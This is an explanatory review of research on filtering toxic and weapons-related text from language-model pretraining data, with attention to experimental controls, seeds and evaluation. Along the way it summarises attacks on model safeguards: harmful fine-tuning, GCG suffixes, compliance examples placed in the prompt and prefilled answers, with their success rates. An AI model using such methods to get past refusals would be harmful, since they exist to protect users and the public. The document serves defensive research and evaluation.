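In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied filters for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They replaced the removed text with new text from a larger pool, so that both models had the same number of examples. This avoids repeating text, and the new text does little harm to the comparison if it comes from the same source. The method requires spare text, but DCLM-Baseline has plenty for a 500-billion-token experiment.

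Longpre and colleagues did not replace the text they filtered out, and they acknowledge that the smaller corpus may account for some of the decline in question answering after toxicity filtering.

### What the filter catches and what it misses

Researchers need to know both the filter's recall (the share of the target text that it removes) and its precision (the share of the removed text that is target text).

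Suppose that 1 per cent of documents are on target and a filter flags 9.3 per cent, the same share as Tice and colleagues' blocklist. Even if the filter catches every target document, its precision is only about 11 per cent (1 ÷ 9.3), so at least 89 per cent of the documents it removes are off target.

The 1 per cent figure is invented, and Tice and colleagues' real precision may have been much higher, since they wanted to remove most discussion of AI. Figures from O'Brien and colleagues allow a rough estimate from real data. In their midtraining data, a list of biology keywords flagged 9.36 per cent of documents, and a classifier then reviewed those and confirmed 4.96 per cent of all documents. If the classifier was right, the keyword list had a precision of about 53 per cent. Their stronger filter removed everything the list flagged, because they preferred losing harmless text to missing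 dangerous text.

Low precision doesn't invalidate such a comparison, but the comparison then measures the effect of everything the filter removes. A developer deciding whether to use the filter needs to know that combined effect. The comparison can't show whether text about AI alone makes models misbehave if the filter also removes a lot of ordinary software documentation.

If a filter has low recall, it misses much of the text on a subject, and the "filtered" model still trains on that text. The comparison then makes the subject look less important than it is. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) tested a quality filter trained to favour text like Wikipedia. The filter removed 15 per cent of sentences but kept 93.5 per cent of the harmful ones, whereas removing the same share at random would have kept only about 85 per cent of them.

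*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* measured how labelling errors affect filtering by flipping some of a classifier's labels. Even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Researchers can partly compensate by lowering the score at which they remove text, which raises recall but reduces precision. In those experiments, a lower cut-off removed medical knowledge more thoroughly but also made models worse at everything else.

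A classifier's test score is a poor guide to how well it will filter. Chen and colleagues' best classifier had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.96 out of 1, but they measured this on documents written by language models. When they combined it with another classifier to filter real pretraining data, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on questions about dangerous weapons than the one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the real documents were too different from the artificial ones.

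Even a filter with perfect recall may not stop a model from learning what was removed. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) removed from a training corpus every example of an unusual English construction, as in "a beautiful five days". Models trained on the filtered corpus still learned the construction, with the help of related ones.

### Controlling for the topic mix

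Removing one subject from a corpus increases the share of every other subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most strongly medical documents from FineWeb-Edu, which held 20 per cent of its tokens, then trained filtered and unfiltered models for the same number of steps. The filtered models' loss was 0.02 to 0.03 lower on the remaining kinds of text, probably because they had 25 per cent more training on such text. Their loss was 0.30 to 0.49 higher on biology questions, which the researchers had hoped not to affect.

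O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the data mix steady during the midtraining of one model. They replaced the removed documents with ones the classifier had approved that contained the same kinds of keywords. This kept the amount of science similar, but any dangerous documents the classifier had wrongly approved could appear more often.

A more general control is to remove an equal amount of random text. If G is a random selection of the same size as F, the comparison becomes:

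effect of the subject = B(model trained on D − F + R) − B(model trained on D − G + R)

Researchers replace the removed text in the same way for both models, so that both get the same amount of training and repetition. If the random cut changes behaviour as much as the filter does, the subject of the removed text probably didn't matter. For a biology filter, a stricter comparison would remove harmless biology text instead of random text, so that both models lose a similar amount of science.

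Such controls are common in research on quality filters. *TBDFiltering* (2026), for example, trained Gemma 3 models on 172 billion tokens chosen by a filter and compared them with a model trained on randomly sampled text. Longpre, O'Brien, Chen, Tice, Glarou and their colleagues all trained models from scratch to study the removal of a subject or of toxic text, but their main comparisons don't include a model trained on data cut at random.

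*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) shows why this omission matters, although it studied fine-tuning rather than pretraining. It compared removing the 244 examples out of 1,000 that a forecasting method had identified as likely to cause misbehaviour with removing 244 at random. Removing the identified examples led to less misbehaviour than random removal on Qwen3.5-4B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. On GPT-4.1, random removal led to less misbehaviour, and a second set of forecasts gave the same result. Without the random removal for comparison, any improvement on GPT-4.1 would have looked like evidence for the forecasts.

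Longpre and colleagues' results allow a weaker check, because they cut C4 to similar sizes in several ways:

| Text removed from C4 | Corpus remaining | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quality | 73% | +1.2% |
| Most toxic | 76% | −2.0% |
| Highest quality | 73% | −3.1% |

The amount of text removed can't explain these differences, so it matters which text is missing. But without also removing text at random for comparison, we can't tell how much of the 2.0 per cent drop came from losing toxic text and how much from having less text overall.

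Researchers can also compare the models on unrelated abilities. If the filtered model does as well as the baseline on mathematics and history, its training probably wasn't worse overall. They often support this by reporting no significant difference, but their test may just have been too noisy to find one. An equivalence test is better because it checks whether the change is small enough to fall inside a chosen margin. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) used one in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences, and gave every model the same number of steps and tokens. On 3,000 non-viral proteins, the change in loss was within their margin of 0.02. For comparison, filtering raised the loss on viral proteins by around 0.4 in their 650-million-parameter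 models.

### One run per condition

Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. For Tice and colleagues' models, that is 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion, or about 2.3 × 10²² operations. Each run would take around 20,000 H100 hours, so three runs for each of their four main conditions would have taken about 240,000 hours. In *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (Fortune, 2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI said that such work is rare in public research because of the time and expense. She said that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic could afford it but reveal little about their pretraining.

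With only one pretraining run per condition, researchers can't measure how much their results would vary if they repeated pretraining with another seed. Many papers still have error bars, but these often show other kinds of variation. Tice and colleagues' bars show variation between eight ways of formatting the questions, and Glarou and Jaggi averaged over three fine-tuning runs that all started from the same pretrained model.

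The best evidence on this comes from *DataDecide*, for which Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. This took about 820,000 H100 hours, 41 times as many as one of Tice and colleagues' runs. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation in accuracy between seeds reached 2 percentage points for some corpora.

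If single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 2.8 points. Chance alone would then produce a gap of more than 5.5 points about one time in 20. With three runs per condition, the corresponding gap between the averages would be 3.2 points. A standard deviation of 2 points is at the high end of what Magnusson and colleagues found, and an average over several tests should vary less than a single test. Still, a difference of one or two points between single runs is weak evidence either that a filter had an effect or that it did no harm.

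Larger gaps are more convincing, such as the 14 points between Tice and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered base models on questions about AI misbehaviour. But nobody has measured how much scores on those questions vary between seeds, and scores on the PolyPythias bias tests varied widely. One model in a pair could also come from an abnormal run. Van der Wal and colleagues found two outliers among the ten runs at their largest model size. Both had sudden jumps in loss, which researchers can at least check for in their own training logs.

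Smaller models make it practical to repeat training runs. Li and colleagues, who studied toxic text, trained two 1-billion-parameter models on each of six data mixtures. Each run took no more than 192 GPU hours, so all 12 together used less than an eighth of the GPU time of one run by Tice and colleagues.

But small runs don't always predict large ones. Magnusson and colleagues ranked their corpora using models with 150 million parameters, then checked the ranking at 1 billion. The small-model ranking was correct for about 80 per cent of pairs of corpora. Eight methods of extrapolating from several model sizes were no more accurate for the same compute.

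A test predicts well if scores differ more between corpora than between seeds. Small models often fail hard questions whatever their training data, so Magnusson and colleagues also measured the probability a model assigned to the correct answer. With this measure, predictions based on two coding tests improved from little better than guessing to about 80 per cent correct. Glarou and Jaggi used a similar measure for medical questions. These tests cover knowledge and skill, but small models may be worse at predicting whether large ones will refuse a request or behave deceptively.

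Rankings can also reverse with more training. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared a pool of about 670 million tokens of web text with five filtered versions of it, one of which kept only 13 per cent. With enough training, models trained on the full pool did better than those trained on any filtered version, and larger models reached this point sooner. The filtered versions contained fewer different documents, which probably became a bigger handicap as training went on. Someone who had run only small or short experiments could have chosen the wrong corpus.

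### Testing again after post-training

Post-training can hide a difference between base models or create one, so researchers should repeat the comparison after post-training both models with the same conversations, preference data and settings. If these differed, researchers couldn't tell whether a remaining difference came from the filter or from post-training.

Post-training can reverse a result, and testing at only one stage would miss the reversal. Tice and colleagues' model trained with extra text about misbehaving AI did worse than the unfiltered baseline before post-training and better afterwards.

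Identical post-training can also put back some of what the filter removed. Safety conversations often cover weapons, abuse or AI misbehaviour so that the model learns how to respond. Running the original filter over the post-training data would show how much of the filtered subject it contains. Researchers could then report results with and without those conversations.

### Removing text or adding it

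Researchers can add text to a clean corpus instead of removing it from a full one. Li and colleagues kept the amount of C4 constant and added increasing amounts of text from 4chan, for a total of 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. This largely avoids the problem of precision and recall, because they knew what they had added. They could also compare the effects of different amounts of 4chan text, and be sure that any harm didn't come from a reduction in the amount of clean text.

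The model with the most 4chan text also trained on 28 per cent more tokens than the model with none, so some of its improvement on other tests could come from the extra training. A control for this would be a model trained on the same amount of additional C4 instead of 4chan text.

Filtering also starts with the natural amount of text on a subject and leaves only what the filter misses, while Li and colleagues started with very little toxic text and increased the amount well above the usual level. If the first few documents on a subject have more effect than later ones, adding text could have a large effect and filtering almost none. The source of the added text matters too, because 4chan has its own slang and habits, and a model may respond to those as well as to the abuse.

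Tice and colleagues compared three models with the same baseline. They removed text about AI from the training data for one model and added synthetic stories and articles about AI, equal to about 1 per cent of the training data, for the other two. The extra training is too small to matter much, but the synthetic documents describe situations from the test questions far more directly than ordinary web pages do. The effect of adding them is therefore weak evidence of how much the web's own discussion of AI matters.

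## What changes when toxic or harmful text is removed?

In 2020, Samuel Gehman and colleagues released RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages that Reddit users had shared. They had language models finish the sentences and scored the results with the Perspective API. The models often produced abuse or obscenity, sometimes even when the opening was harmless. An obvious remedy was to remove toxic text before training. Google had already tried this with a banned-word list for C4, and DeepMind later applied SafeSearch, Google's filter for explicit web content, to the training text for its Gopher and Chinchilla models.

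Filtering makes a base model produce less toxic text, but also makes it slightly worse at recognising toxic text and at answering ordinary questions. Two studies from 2025 argue that a model can end up safer after post-training if its pretraining included some harmful text. They show that adding certain kinds of text can help, but their evidence that filtering alone makes an assistant less safe is much weaker.

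### Filtering C4 and the Pile at several cut-offs

Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters to study how the age, quality, toxicity and sources of pretraining text affect a model. To test toxicity, they removed every document that scored above a cut-off on the Perspective API, using five different cut-offs for both C4 and the Pile, and compared each resulting model with one trained on the full corpus. They also tried C4's banned-word list on both corpora and, on C4, an inverse filter that removed the least toxic documents.

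To measure toxic output, they sampled 25 continuations for each opening in RealToxicityPrompts and checked whether at least one scored 0.5 or higher on the API. They ran a similar test with prompts that mention a gender, race or religion. To measure recognition, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples and tested how reliably it ranked toxic text above harmless text. They also fine-tuned the models to answer questions on subjects ranging from Wikipedia articles to biomedicine. The table shows the changes relative to the model trained on all of C4.

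| Text removed from C4 | Corpus remaining | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
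| Any banned word | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% | not given |

Even with the strictest filter, the model could still easily be prompted to produce toxic text. It produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 55 per cent of toxic openings, down from 85 per cent, and for 20 per cent of harmless openings, down from 42 per cent. The real improvement may be smaller, because the Perspective API was used both to select the training text and to score the output. A model that has rarely seen the words the API flags will score well even if it produces hateful text in words the API misses.

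The model's ability to recognise toxic text fell by much less, and most of the loss was on DynaHate, a set of hateful and harmless messages that people wrote to fool classifiers. On DynaHate's hardest round, the strictest filter reduced the model's score from 84.2 to 75.6, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. On ToxiGen, a collection of subtle machine-written statements about minority groups, the score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. The filtered model could still learn to spot most toxic text from labelled examples, but had more trouble with deliberately tricky messages.

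On the Pile, the strictest filter removed a similar share of the text, about 40 per cent, but had a smaller effect. Toxic output fell by 31.1 per cent and recognition by 2.7 per cent. Each result comes from a single pretraining run, so a difference of one per cent means little by itself. But recognition got worse with every stricter cut-off on both corpora, which would be unlikely if filtering had no effect.

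Longpre and colleagues caution that the losses in question answering may come from having less data. But they list the same training length for all the large models, 185 billion tokens (88,064 steps of about 2.1 million). Dodge and colleagues count about 198 billion tokens in C4 without its word-list filter. Cutting it to 61 per cent leaves roughly 120 billion, so the model trains on the remaining text about one and a half times. Other developers have repeated text more than this without much harm, so a shortage of text probably explains only a small part of the loss. Question answering also improved when the inverse filter removed 8 per cent of C4, which supports this explanation.

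The kind of text removed seems to matter more than the amount. Toxicity filters are likely to remove many books, and a lot of well-written English with them, because books have the most profanity of any kind of text in the Pile. When Longpre and colleagues left books out of the Pile, they removed only 7 per cent of the text. Toxic output fell by 6.2 per cent, and question-answering performance fell by 2.7 per cent, as much as it did under the strictest toxicity filter on C4.

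Quality filters had the opposite effect on toxicity. Removing low-quality text from C4 raised toxic output by 7 to 11 per cent, and removing the highest-quality text also raised it, by 9.7 per cent. Either the explanation is more complicated than the filter leaving a larger share of toxic text in the corpus, or changes of about 10 per cent between single runs are partly chance. If they are, the 9 per cent improvement at the 0.9 cut-off is weak evidence, though the 52 per cent improvement at 0.3 is still good evidence.

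A developer who wants less toxic output without losing too much text would do better with a toxicity cut-off of about 0.7 than with the banned-word list. The two reduced toxic output by similar amounts, but the word list removed about 50% more text. Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers prioritise the model's ability to recognise toxic text during pretraining, because they can reduce toxic output later by other means.

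### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li and colleagues trained OLMo models with 1 billion parameters on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. The posts made up 0 to 25 per cent of the training text. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic.

Their main method was steering, also called inference-time intervention. It works as follows:

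1. Run toxic and harmless sentences through the model and record the activations, the numbers that each part of the model computes. The relevant parts here are attention heads, which combine information from different tokens.
2. For each head, train a probe, a simple linear classifier that predicts from the activations whether a sentence is toxic. This gives a direction that corresponds to toxicity.
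3. While the model generates text, shift the activations of the 30 heads with the most accurate probes away from toxicity. A larger shift means stronger steering.

The table compares a model trained only on C4 ("clean") with one whose training text was 10 per cent 4chan. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100. Loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so a higher loss means less fluent writing.

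| Treatment | ToxiGen: clean | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan | Loss: clean | Loss: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Polite instructions in the prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
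| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The 4chan model started out more toxic than the clean model but was less toxic after every treatment. Under weak steering, its ToxiGen score was less than half the clean model's, and neither model lost much fluency. Steering helped less when 4chan text made up more than 10 per cent of the training data, although the steered models were still less toxic than the clean one.

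Strong steering reduced the 4chan model's fluency much more than the clean model's, raising its loss by 0.61 compared with 0.28. Comparing the models at similar levels of loss is therefore fairer than comparing them at the same steering strength. The 4chan model under medium steering has about the same loss as the clean model under strong steering. In that comparison, the 4chan model still does much better on ToxiGen, scoring 8.19 against the clean model's 19.82 (lower is better). Its advantage disappears on RealToxicityPrompts, where it scores 14.28 and the clean model scores 13.33.

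The result for direct preference optimisation is more convincing. This method trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and developers use it far more often than steering. After this training, the two models had nearly the same loss, but the 4chan model was much less toxic on both tests. Supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, another standard method, gave the 4chan model only a slight advantage.

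Li and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, a program that searches for a string of characters to make a model comply with a harmful request. It succeeded about 80 per cent of the time against both unsteered models. With strong steering, its success rate fell to 46 per cent against the clean model and 38.5 per cent against the 4chan model. They used only 200 requests, so chance could easily produce the gap between the two steered models.

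Moderate amounts of 4chan text also slightly improved scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, perhaps because these models trained on more tokens (about 11 per cent more for the model with 10 per cent 4chan text). The extra tokens can hardly explain why, after preference training, that model was 29 per cent less toxic than the clean model on ToxiGen and 56 per cent less toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. A bigger limitation is that the comparison is between almost no toxic text and 10 per cent 4chan, which is little help in deciding whether to remove the toxic text in an ordinary web crawl.

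### Why toxic text might help

Li and colleagues think a model that rarely sees toxic text represents toxicity poorly. A language model has to keep track of far more features of text than it has internal dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. If the direction for toxicity lies close to the one for slang, steering away from toxicity will also distort harmless slang. They define a feature's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature:

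entanglement of feature i = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|,

where each v is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them.

They first tested this in a tiny model that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. With N features and M dimensions, the highest entanglement is at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)), or 0.43 here, so some overlap was unavoidable. The features that were rare in the training data were the most entangled. As they became more common, their entanglement fell to about the level of the other features.

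The OLMo experiments measured how well probes could detect toxicity, rather than measuring entanglement itself. Probes on the model trained with 25 per cent 4chan text were on average about one percentage point more accurate than those on the clean model, and more heads had very accurate probes. Of the 50 tokens closest to the toxicity direction in each model, about 11 were toxic in the 4chan model, compared with six in the clean one.

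These differences all fit the theory, but they are small, and the fluency results fit it less well. If toxicity is less entangled in the 4chan model, steering away from it should damage other text less, but medium and strong steering damaged it more. This may be because the same steering setting moves the 4chan model's activations further, which would also help explain why its toxicity falls so much. Testing this would require comparing the models after shifts of equal size.

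### SafeLM: rewriting harmful text instead of removing it

Maini and colleagues studied a broader range of harmful text, including abuse and advice on crime, fraud and weapons. Their SafeLM models have 1.7 billion parameters and train mainly on educational web pages, code and mathematics. They used two classifiers to score documents for safety from 0 to 5. They compared training on raw text with training on only the safest documents, and added three kinds of synthetic text one at a time.

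A Llama model with 8 billion parameters rewrote the documents with scores from 1 to 3, and the new versions replaced the originals. Each rewrite took a form such as a textbook chapter, a podcast script or a conversation between parent and child, and explained why the subject is sensitive. In one example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a mother's explanation to her child of what had happened and why it was wrong.

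For documents with scores of 4 or 5, the researchers generated conversations in which one person asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses and explains why. They then turned these conversations into what they call "moral education", articles about the moral principle involved, in the style of an educational website.

After pretraining, every model received the same kind of post-training, which included examples of refusals, and then refused almost all direct harmful requests. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Even harmless fine-tuning like this can weaken a model's refusals. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests after this fine-tuning, and its average score on nine general tests.

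| Pretraining text | Attack success rate | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Safest documents only (score 0) | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Safest documents and rewritten text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% | not given |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Inserting a warning tag at random places in harmful training documents reduced the rate further, to about 8 per cent. When the finished model generates text, a search procedure called SafeBeam discards the half of candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag. The model learns what the tag means from the harmful text, so this method wouldn't work if a filter had removed all of that text. Adding the tag only during post-training left the attack success rate at around 30 per cent.

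Maini and colleagues conclude from the second row that filtering makes models less safe, because a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. A difference of five percentage points is weak evidence for this, since they report no repeated pretraining runs. Their filter also excluded documents for mild swearing, mild medical advice or a passing reference to politics or religion, so a model trained only on documents that scored 0 missed a lot of ordinary text.

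The runs may also have differed in length. Maini and colleagues say they used the same training settings, but they don't give each run's token count or say that the counts matched. The scores on general tests are so close that a large difference in length seems unlikely.

The improvement from 43.8 to 20.0 per cent is much larger, but it comes from adding text rather than from keeping the original harmful text. The added refusals demonstrate the behaviour that the test measures. A model trained on raw text plus the same refusals and moral education might do just as well, or better. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether removing or rewriting text helped.

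### A retest of SafeLM under attack

O'Brien and colleagues retested two post-trained SafeLM models with similar general abilities, one trained on raw text and the other on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. They gave the models 250 harmful requests and had GPT-4o judge whether each model tried to comply and whether its answer was any good.

One attack fine-tuned the models for about 1,200 steps on 3,900 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The filtered model resisted this only slightly better than the unfiltered one. Another attack put examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests into the prompt before the real request, and the filtered model was much more vulnerable to this than the unfiltered one. Both models held up fairly well against a version of GCG and against direct changes to their activations.

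Circuit breaking is a post-training method that changes the internal activations that harmful requests produce. It protected both models well, so it made more difference to refusals than the filter did.

These results partly support Maini and colleagues, since the filtered model was easier to lead astray with examples. The filter also did little to protect against someone deliberately fine-tuning the model. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is better at keeping out precise knowledge than at changing a model's tendencies, and warn that results from such small models may not apply to larger ones.

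### When to introduce the safety text

Two studies from 2026 build on SafeLM. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. They varied when the rewritten text and refusals first appeared: at the start, after 20 per cent of the tokens, after 60 per cent, or never. Until this text appeared, each model trained only on documents judged safe.

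With ordinary text generation, the base models that started getting the safety text after 20 or 60 per cent of training were the safest, and the one that never got it was the least safe. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, starting at 20 per cent worked best. With SafeBeam, which relies on the warning tag, starting at the beginning of training worked better, presumably because the model then had longer to learn to connect the tag with harmful text.

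This study controls for training length but has no model trained on raw text, so it can't show whether training on safe documents alone is worse than training on an ordinary corpus. It does show that safe documents alone are worse than safe documents plus safety text, which isn't surprising when the safety text includes refusals.

The timing result is also harder to interpret because models that started earlier saw more safety text, as Sam and colleagues acknowledge. They point out that more of this text didn't consistently make a model safer, so the amount can't be the whole explanation. The error bars for ordinary generation appear to cover repeated sampling from one model rather than repeated pretraining, so the difference between starting at 20 and at 60 per cent may not replicate.

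General abilities changed little except on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, where the model trained with safety text from the start scored 12.7 per cent and the one trained only on safe documents scored 6.0. The rewriting may have preserved facts that the filter removed. But in the original SafeLM experiment, the model trained on raw text and the one trained on only the safest documents had nearly equal TriviaQA scores, so filtering doesn't always lower factual recall.

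### Teaching a model to check its own text

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, kept the harmful text but labelled it, a method they call safety reflection. They divided each training document into passages of up to about 100 words and used a small safety classifier to judge each one. After every passage they inserted a short verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", with a category such as violence if it was unsafe. After an unsafe verdict they also inserted the marker that ends a document, so the model learned to stop there.

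One study trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, and compared a model that saw safety verdicts in both pretraining and post-training with one that saw them only in post-training. The model with verdicts in both stages identified 91.2 per cent of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4 per cent for the other model, but raised slightly more false alarms. It also complied with fewer harmful requests under attack, partly because it made fewer mistakes in judging its own text.

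The protection depends heavily on who controls the model. Li, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned their model, SafeLM and an ordinary model on harmful examples mixed with a few safety examples, and prompted their own model to begin with a verdict. Their model then complied with 7 per cent of harmful requests, while the other two each complied with over 75 per cent. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could take both measures. Without them, their model's compliance rate rose to 79.5 per cent, so the method offers little protection for a model that anyone can download and fine-tune.

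They also built an artificial world of medical facts to test whether a model can learn something harmful from harmless text. In this world, it is acceptable to tell someone that a drug causes heart failure, but not to tell them which drug to use to cause it. They removed all text of the second kind, trained a model with 135 million parameters and post-trained it to refuse requests for that kind of information.

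The model could still work out the answers by reversing the permitted facts. When the researchers wrote the start of its answer, it gave harmful answers to 30.6 per cent of requests. Rewriting the harmful text as warnings gave a higher rate, 43 per cent. Removing every mention of a harmful outcome brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5 to 53.9 per cent. With safety reflection, the rate was 7.6 per cent and accuracy was 75 per cent.

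In the SafeLM experiment, by contrast, rewriting worked better than removal. The results probably differ because an attacker in the artificial world needs only the name of a dangerous drug, and a warning about the drug still includes it. A model doesn't need to lack any knowledge to refuse most of the requests used to test SafeLM.

### Does filtering leave a model unable to recognise harm?

Li et al. and Maini et al. think these results arise because a model needs to see harmful text to recognise and avoid it. A sceptic would answer that the filtered models had less text to learn from, and that imperfect classifiers had removed a lot of harmless material along with the harmful.

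The smaller size of a filtered corpus is a poor explanation for the loss of recognition. Longpre and colleagues got their best results on every recognition test from a model trained without the *least* toxic documents. Its corpus was also smaller than the full one, so the improvement came from the larger share of toxic text. The more accurate probes in the 4chan model also fit this explanation.

"Unable" is far too strong. With the 0.5 cut-off, which removed a quarter of C4, recognition was less than 2 per cent lower after the models had trained on labelled examples. Developers could probably make up a loss that small with more examples in post-training. The 5.2 per cent fall came from a filter that removed 39 per cent of an already cleaned corpus, and much of that text can't have been toxic in any ordinary sense.

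The sceptic's explanation is stronger for question answering. A model has no obvious need for insults to answer questions about Wikipedia articles, but it could well need the books and long discussions that contain them. If so, a more precise filter should harm question answering less. Researchers could test this by removing only the toxic sentences from each document, or by having people check what the filter flags.

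The claim that filtering makes an assistant less safe has the least support. It rests mainly on a five-point gap between two SafeLM models and on the filtered model's weakness to examples in the prompt. Both results come from the same small family of models. A direct test would add the same refusals to raw and filtered text, train on each version for the same number of tokens with several seeds, and compare the models after identical post-training. If the raw version were safer, developers would have a good reason to stop filtering for toxicity. Until someone runs that experiment, a light filter seems sensible for a base model that people will use directly, while the training data for a content moderation model should keep the toxic text.

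## What changes when dangerous technical knowledge is removed?

If researchers remove biology texts related to weapons from the training data, the model knows much less about the subject, and later training restores the knowledge only slowly. The best public evidence is *Deep Ignorance*, for which Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. Filtering hardly harmed the models' other abilities. But the filtered models could still use information supplied in the prompt, and experiments at Anthropic and OpenAI found that filtering had a smaller effect or none. O'Brien, who led the filtering work, has since worried that the paper made filtering look better than it is.

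### How the filter works

EleutherAI carried out the project with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, and the University of Oxford. They wanted a safeguard that would still work after a model's weights were released. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads the weights can undo this, normally with a few hundred steps of further training. A model that never learned the information cannot reveal it, even if it no longer refuses.

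The researchers avoided dangerous material and worked with proxy knowledge, meaning harmless knowledge (such as how viruses copy their genes) that tends to go with dangerous knowledge. They used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public benchmark whose biology part comes with 24,453 scientific papers on proxy subjects and 66,360 on general biology.

O'Brien and colleagues trained every model on about 500 billion tokens of DCLM web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining text. Half of the midtraining text was more DCLM, and the rest was mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia and examples of instructions with answers. They included more science than usual so that the unfiltered baseline would do reasonably well on the WMDP questions.

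The filter has two stages:

1. **Keyword list.** A Llama model with 70 billion parameters picked out scientific terms from 15,231 of the proxy papers, then checked that each term was relevant to biological risk. The researchers kept a term only if proxy papers accounted for at least 40 per cent of its occurrences, which left 6,178 terms. A program flags every document that contains two or more of them.
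2. **Classifier.** A small language model called ModernBERT estimates the probability that a flagged document contains proxy knowledge, one chunk at a time. The program removes the document if any chunk scores above 0.0105, so a suspicion of about one per cent is enough.

Nearly all the classifier's labelled examples were scientific papers, but web pages present the same facts differently. O'Brien and colleagues therefore had a model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and added web pages that another model had labelled. They then combined the two stages in several ways.

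| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Midtraining documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 8.42% (keywords only) | 9.36% (keywords only) |
| Weak | 8.42% (keywords only) | 4.96% (keywords, then classifier) |
| Extra weak | 0.94% (keywords, then a lenient classifier) | 2.02% (keywords, then a lenient classifier) |

The keyword list matches a lot of ordinary medical writing. For example, the strong filter would remove a page that used "inactivated vaccine" and "memory B cells" to explain how vaccines work, because both terms are on the list. The classifier is meant to keep such pages. Preparing it and running both stages over all the text took 0.83 per cent as much computation as training one model. The strong filter uses even less because it only looks up words.

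The keyword list found 98 per cent of the labelled test documents that contained proxy knowledge, but the share is probably lower on the web. Many of the test documents were papers from the same collection as the keywords, or rewrites of those papers. The web pages in the test were ones the list had already flagged, so the test left out pages that discussed the subject in different words.

### Repairing WMDP-Bio

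The biology test, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Subject experts wrote it to measure knowledge related to biological weapons without including anything dangerous. One question asks what a particular enzyme does when influenza viruses reproduce, which any virology textbook would explain.

A model can answer many of the questions without knowing the biology. The correct answer to the influenza question is the longest, and someone who always picked the longest option would score 46 per cent on the whole test, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. When O'Brien and colleagues showed three large open models only the options, without the questions, the models scored between 50 and 55 per cent.

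They therefore made two repaired versions. For the first, called Robust MCQA (multiple-choice question answering), they dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. Three random guessers would all be right on only about 20 of the original 1,273 questions, so most of the 405 must have contained some clue.

In the second version, Verified Cloze, the model never sees the options side by side. The researchers take each possible answer in turn and calculate

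score(answer) = log p(answer | question) ÷ length of answer,

then count the model as correct if the right answer has the highest score. Without the division, long answers would lose simply because they contain more tokens, each of which lowers the total probability. The method doesn't work for questions with options like "all of the above", so O'Brien and colleagues left out 197 questions and kept 1,076.

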